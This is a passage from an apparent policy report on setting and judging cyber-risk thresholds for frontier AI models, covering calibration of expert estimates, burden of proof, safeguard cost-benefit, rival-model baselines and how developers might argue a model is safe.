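| 16 | 76% |

If the median is likely to double before the next assessment, a developer that waits for it to reach 10 will probably act too late. To keep the chance of having crossed the threshold by the next assessment below 10%, the developer would need to set an alert at a median of about 2. More precise evidence would allow a later alert. If σ were half as large, the range around 4 would narrow to between 2.3 and 7, and the developer could set the alert at a median of 3.2.

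The calculation assumes that the 90% range is well calibrated, but specialists are often overconfident. If ranges like this one contained the truth only 70% of the time, the chance that the true factor is already at least 10 would be about 20% instead of 9%.

The burden of proof matters even more. If a developer must show with 95% confidence that the factor is below 10, the median can be no higher than 3.3, so the model in the example fails. If critics must instead show with 95% confidence that the factor is at least 10, the median must be at least about 30. For any median between 3.3 and 30, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

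When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. According to GovAI, the company explained that the tests for determining this take longer as models approach a threshold. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after its experts judged that the model was below the cyber threshold, although it had set off the alert. The two decisions concerned different models and different standards, so the contrast doesn't show that either company was wrong.

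### What needless restriction costs

Always putting the burden on the developer can lead to restrictions on models that don't need them. At a median of 4, there is a 91% chance that the model is below the threshold, in which case restricting it is unnecessary by the developer's own standard. Those affected would include defenders who could have used the model to find and fix flaws.

A simple rule is to compare the cost of adding safeguards unnecessarily with the cost of omitting them when they are needed. Suppose safeguards would cost users $50 million in lost benefits and would prevent $500 million in damage if the model is past the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that the model is past the threshold is greater than 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. A 37% chance is clearly enough to justify them, while 9% is just short of the cutoff.

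A developer can change this calculation by making the safeguards less costly. If it gives vetted defenders full access and restricts everyone else, the lost benefits might fall to $10 million, and the safeguards would be worthwhile at any chance above 2%. Safeguards that cost defenders little are therefore reasonable on weak evidence, but withdrawing a model from everyone requires much stronger evidence. However, small organisations with no security staff may never apply for vetting, even though they often need the most help.

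Other industries use a similar gradation. Koessler and colleagues describe the UK nuclear industry, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, the usual rule is that a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this rule vague and say it can hold back innovation. Its advantage for AI developers is that they can respond to a 9% chance of having crossed a threshold without taking the most drastic action.

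### Other developers' models as a baseline

The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model passes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

Suppose nine developers release models one after another, and each model cuts the cost of attacks by a factor of 1.3 compared with the best model before it. The ninth model cuts the cost by a factor of 10.6 compared with having no AI, which crosses the threshold, but comparing each release with its rivals' models would never show a reduction by a factor of more than 1.3.

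Comparing a new model with its rivals makes some sense, because if attackers can already download an equally capable model, restricting the new one may do little except inconvenience honest users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that a comparison at release is not conclusive, because users can later retrain such a model and weaken its protections.

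GovAI lists conditions under which matching a rival's weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. GovAI thinks the last condition is unlikely to hold. A developer also has to judge how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, usually without access to the rival's internal tests.

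By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks allowed some form of comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but standards could still fall if each company in turn is only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

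*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a comparable rule in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those that attackers already have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that a provider can quickly shut off access to a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights. A rival's closed model is a weaker excuse for releasing a similarly risky one than an open-weight model is, because regulators could still ask the rival to restrict it.

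A baseline without AI captures the whole increase, but the resulting restrictions can fall on the wrong developers. In the example, restricting only the ninth developer would leave attackers with the eighth model and a cost-reduction factor of 8.2. The other eight developers would face no restriction, even though each contributed just as much. No single company can solve this through its own framework, because someone has to track the total and apply the limit to every developer. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk.

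US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket-launch dangers to 30 in a million, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A similar limit on the total cyberattack risk added by all AI models would stop developers from judging each small increase in isolation. Until such a limit exists, developers could publish both the total saving for attackers since before modern AI and the saving relative to the best model attackers can already use.

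### Raising an alarm and ruling one out

Quite weak evidence is enough to raise an alarm, because an alarm mainly leads to more testing. One confirmed success can be enough, such as the HAWK attack or agents solving RAND's challenges for less than $20. An expert estimate can also be enough if its upper end passes the threshold, even if its median is far below. Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, but the Frontier Model Forum suggests using it as a first filter and then comparing the model with a reference model.

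To rule out a danger, a developer has to show that something is absent, which takes much more. Goemans and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that a model can't add unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards:

- Identify the easiest ways in which the model could help cause serious harm. If it can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
- Choose test tasks for each, and show through expert advice or trials with people that success on the tasks reflects real ability.
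- Test the model in several ways, which may include giving it to people, and show that testers followed best practice in getting the most out of it.
- Write down how the argument could fail.
- Monitor for new kinds of attack after release, and commit in advance to revising the argument if any appear.

Starting with the easiest routes matters because failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of a model's limits than failure on a hard one. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google's hardest challenges but solved 11 of the 12 set at the level of an experienced professional, so those failures couldn't show that it was useless to a novice.

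For a cost threshold, a developer could rule out a large saving more directly by finding expensive steps that AI doesn't help with, such as paying an insider or getting physical access to a building. If these steps make up more than a tenth of the original cost, the whole attack can't become ten times cheaper. The developer would also have to show that the attacker has no cheaper route that avoids these steps, which is the hardest part of the argument to prove.

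Developers of many of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are unable to help attackers, at least at the lowest level of attacker. Agents running on models from early 2026 completed multi-step challenges for users without security knowledge, and later models are more capable. These developers have to argue instead that their safeguards work. In terms of cost, they would need to show that an attacker who has to get round the safeguards, or use the best open-weight model instead, still pays most of what the attack would have cost without AI.
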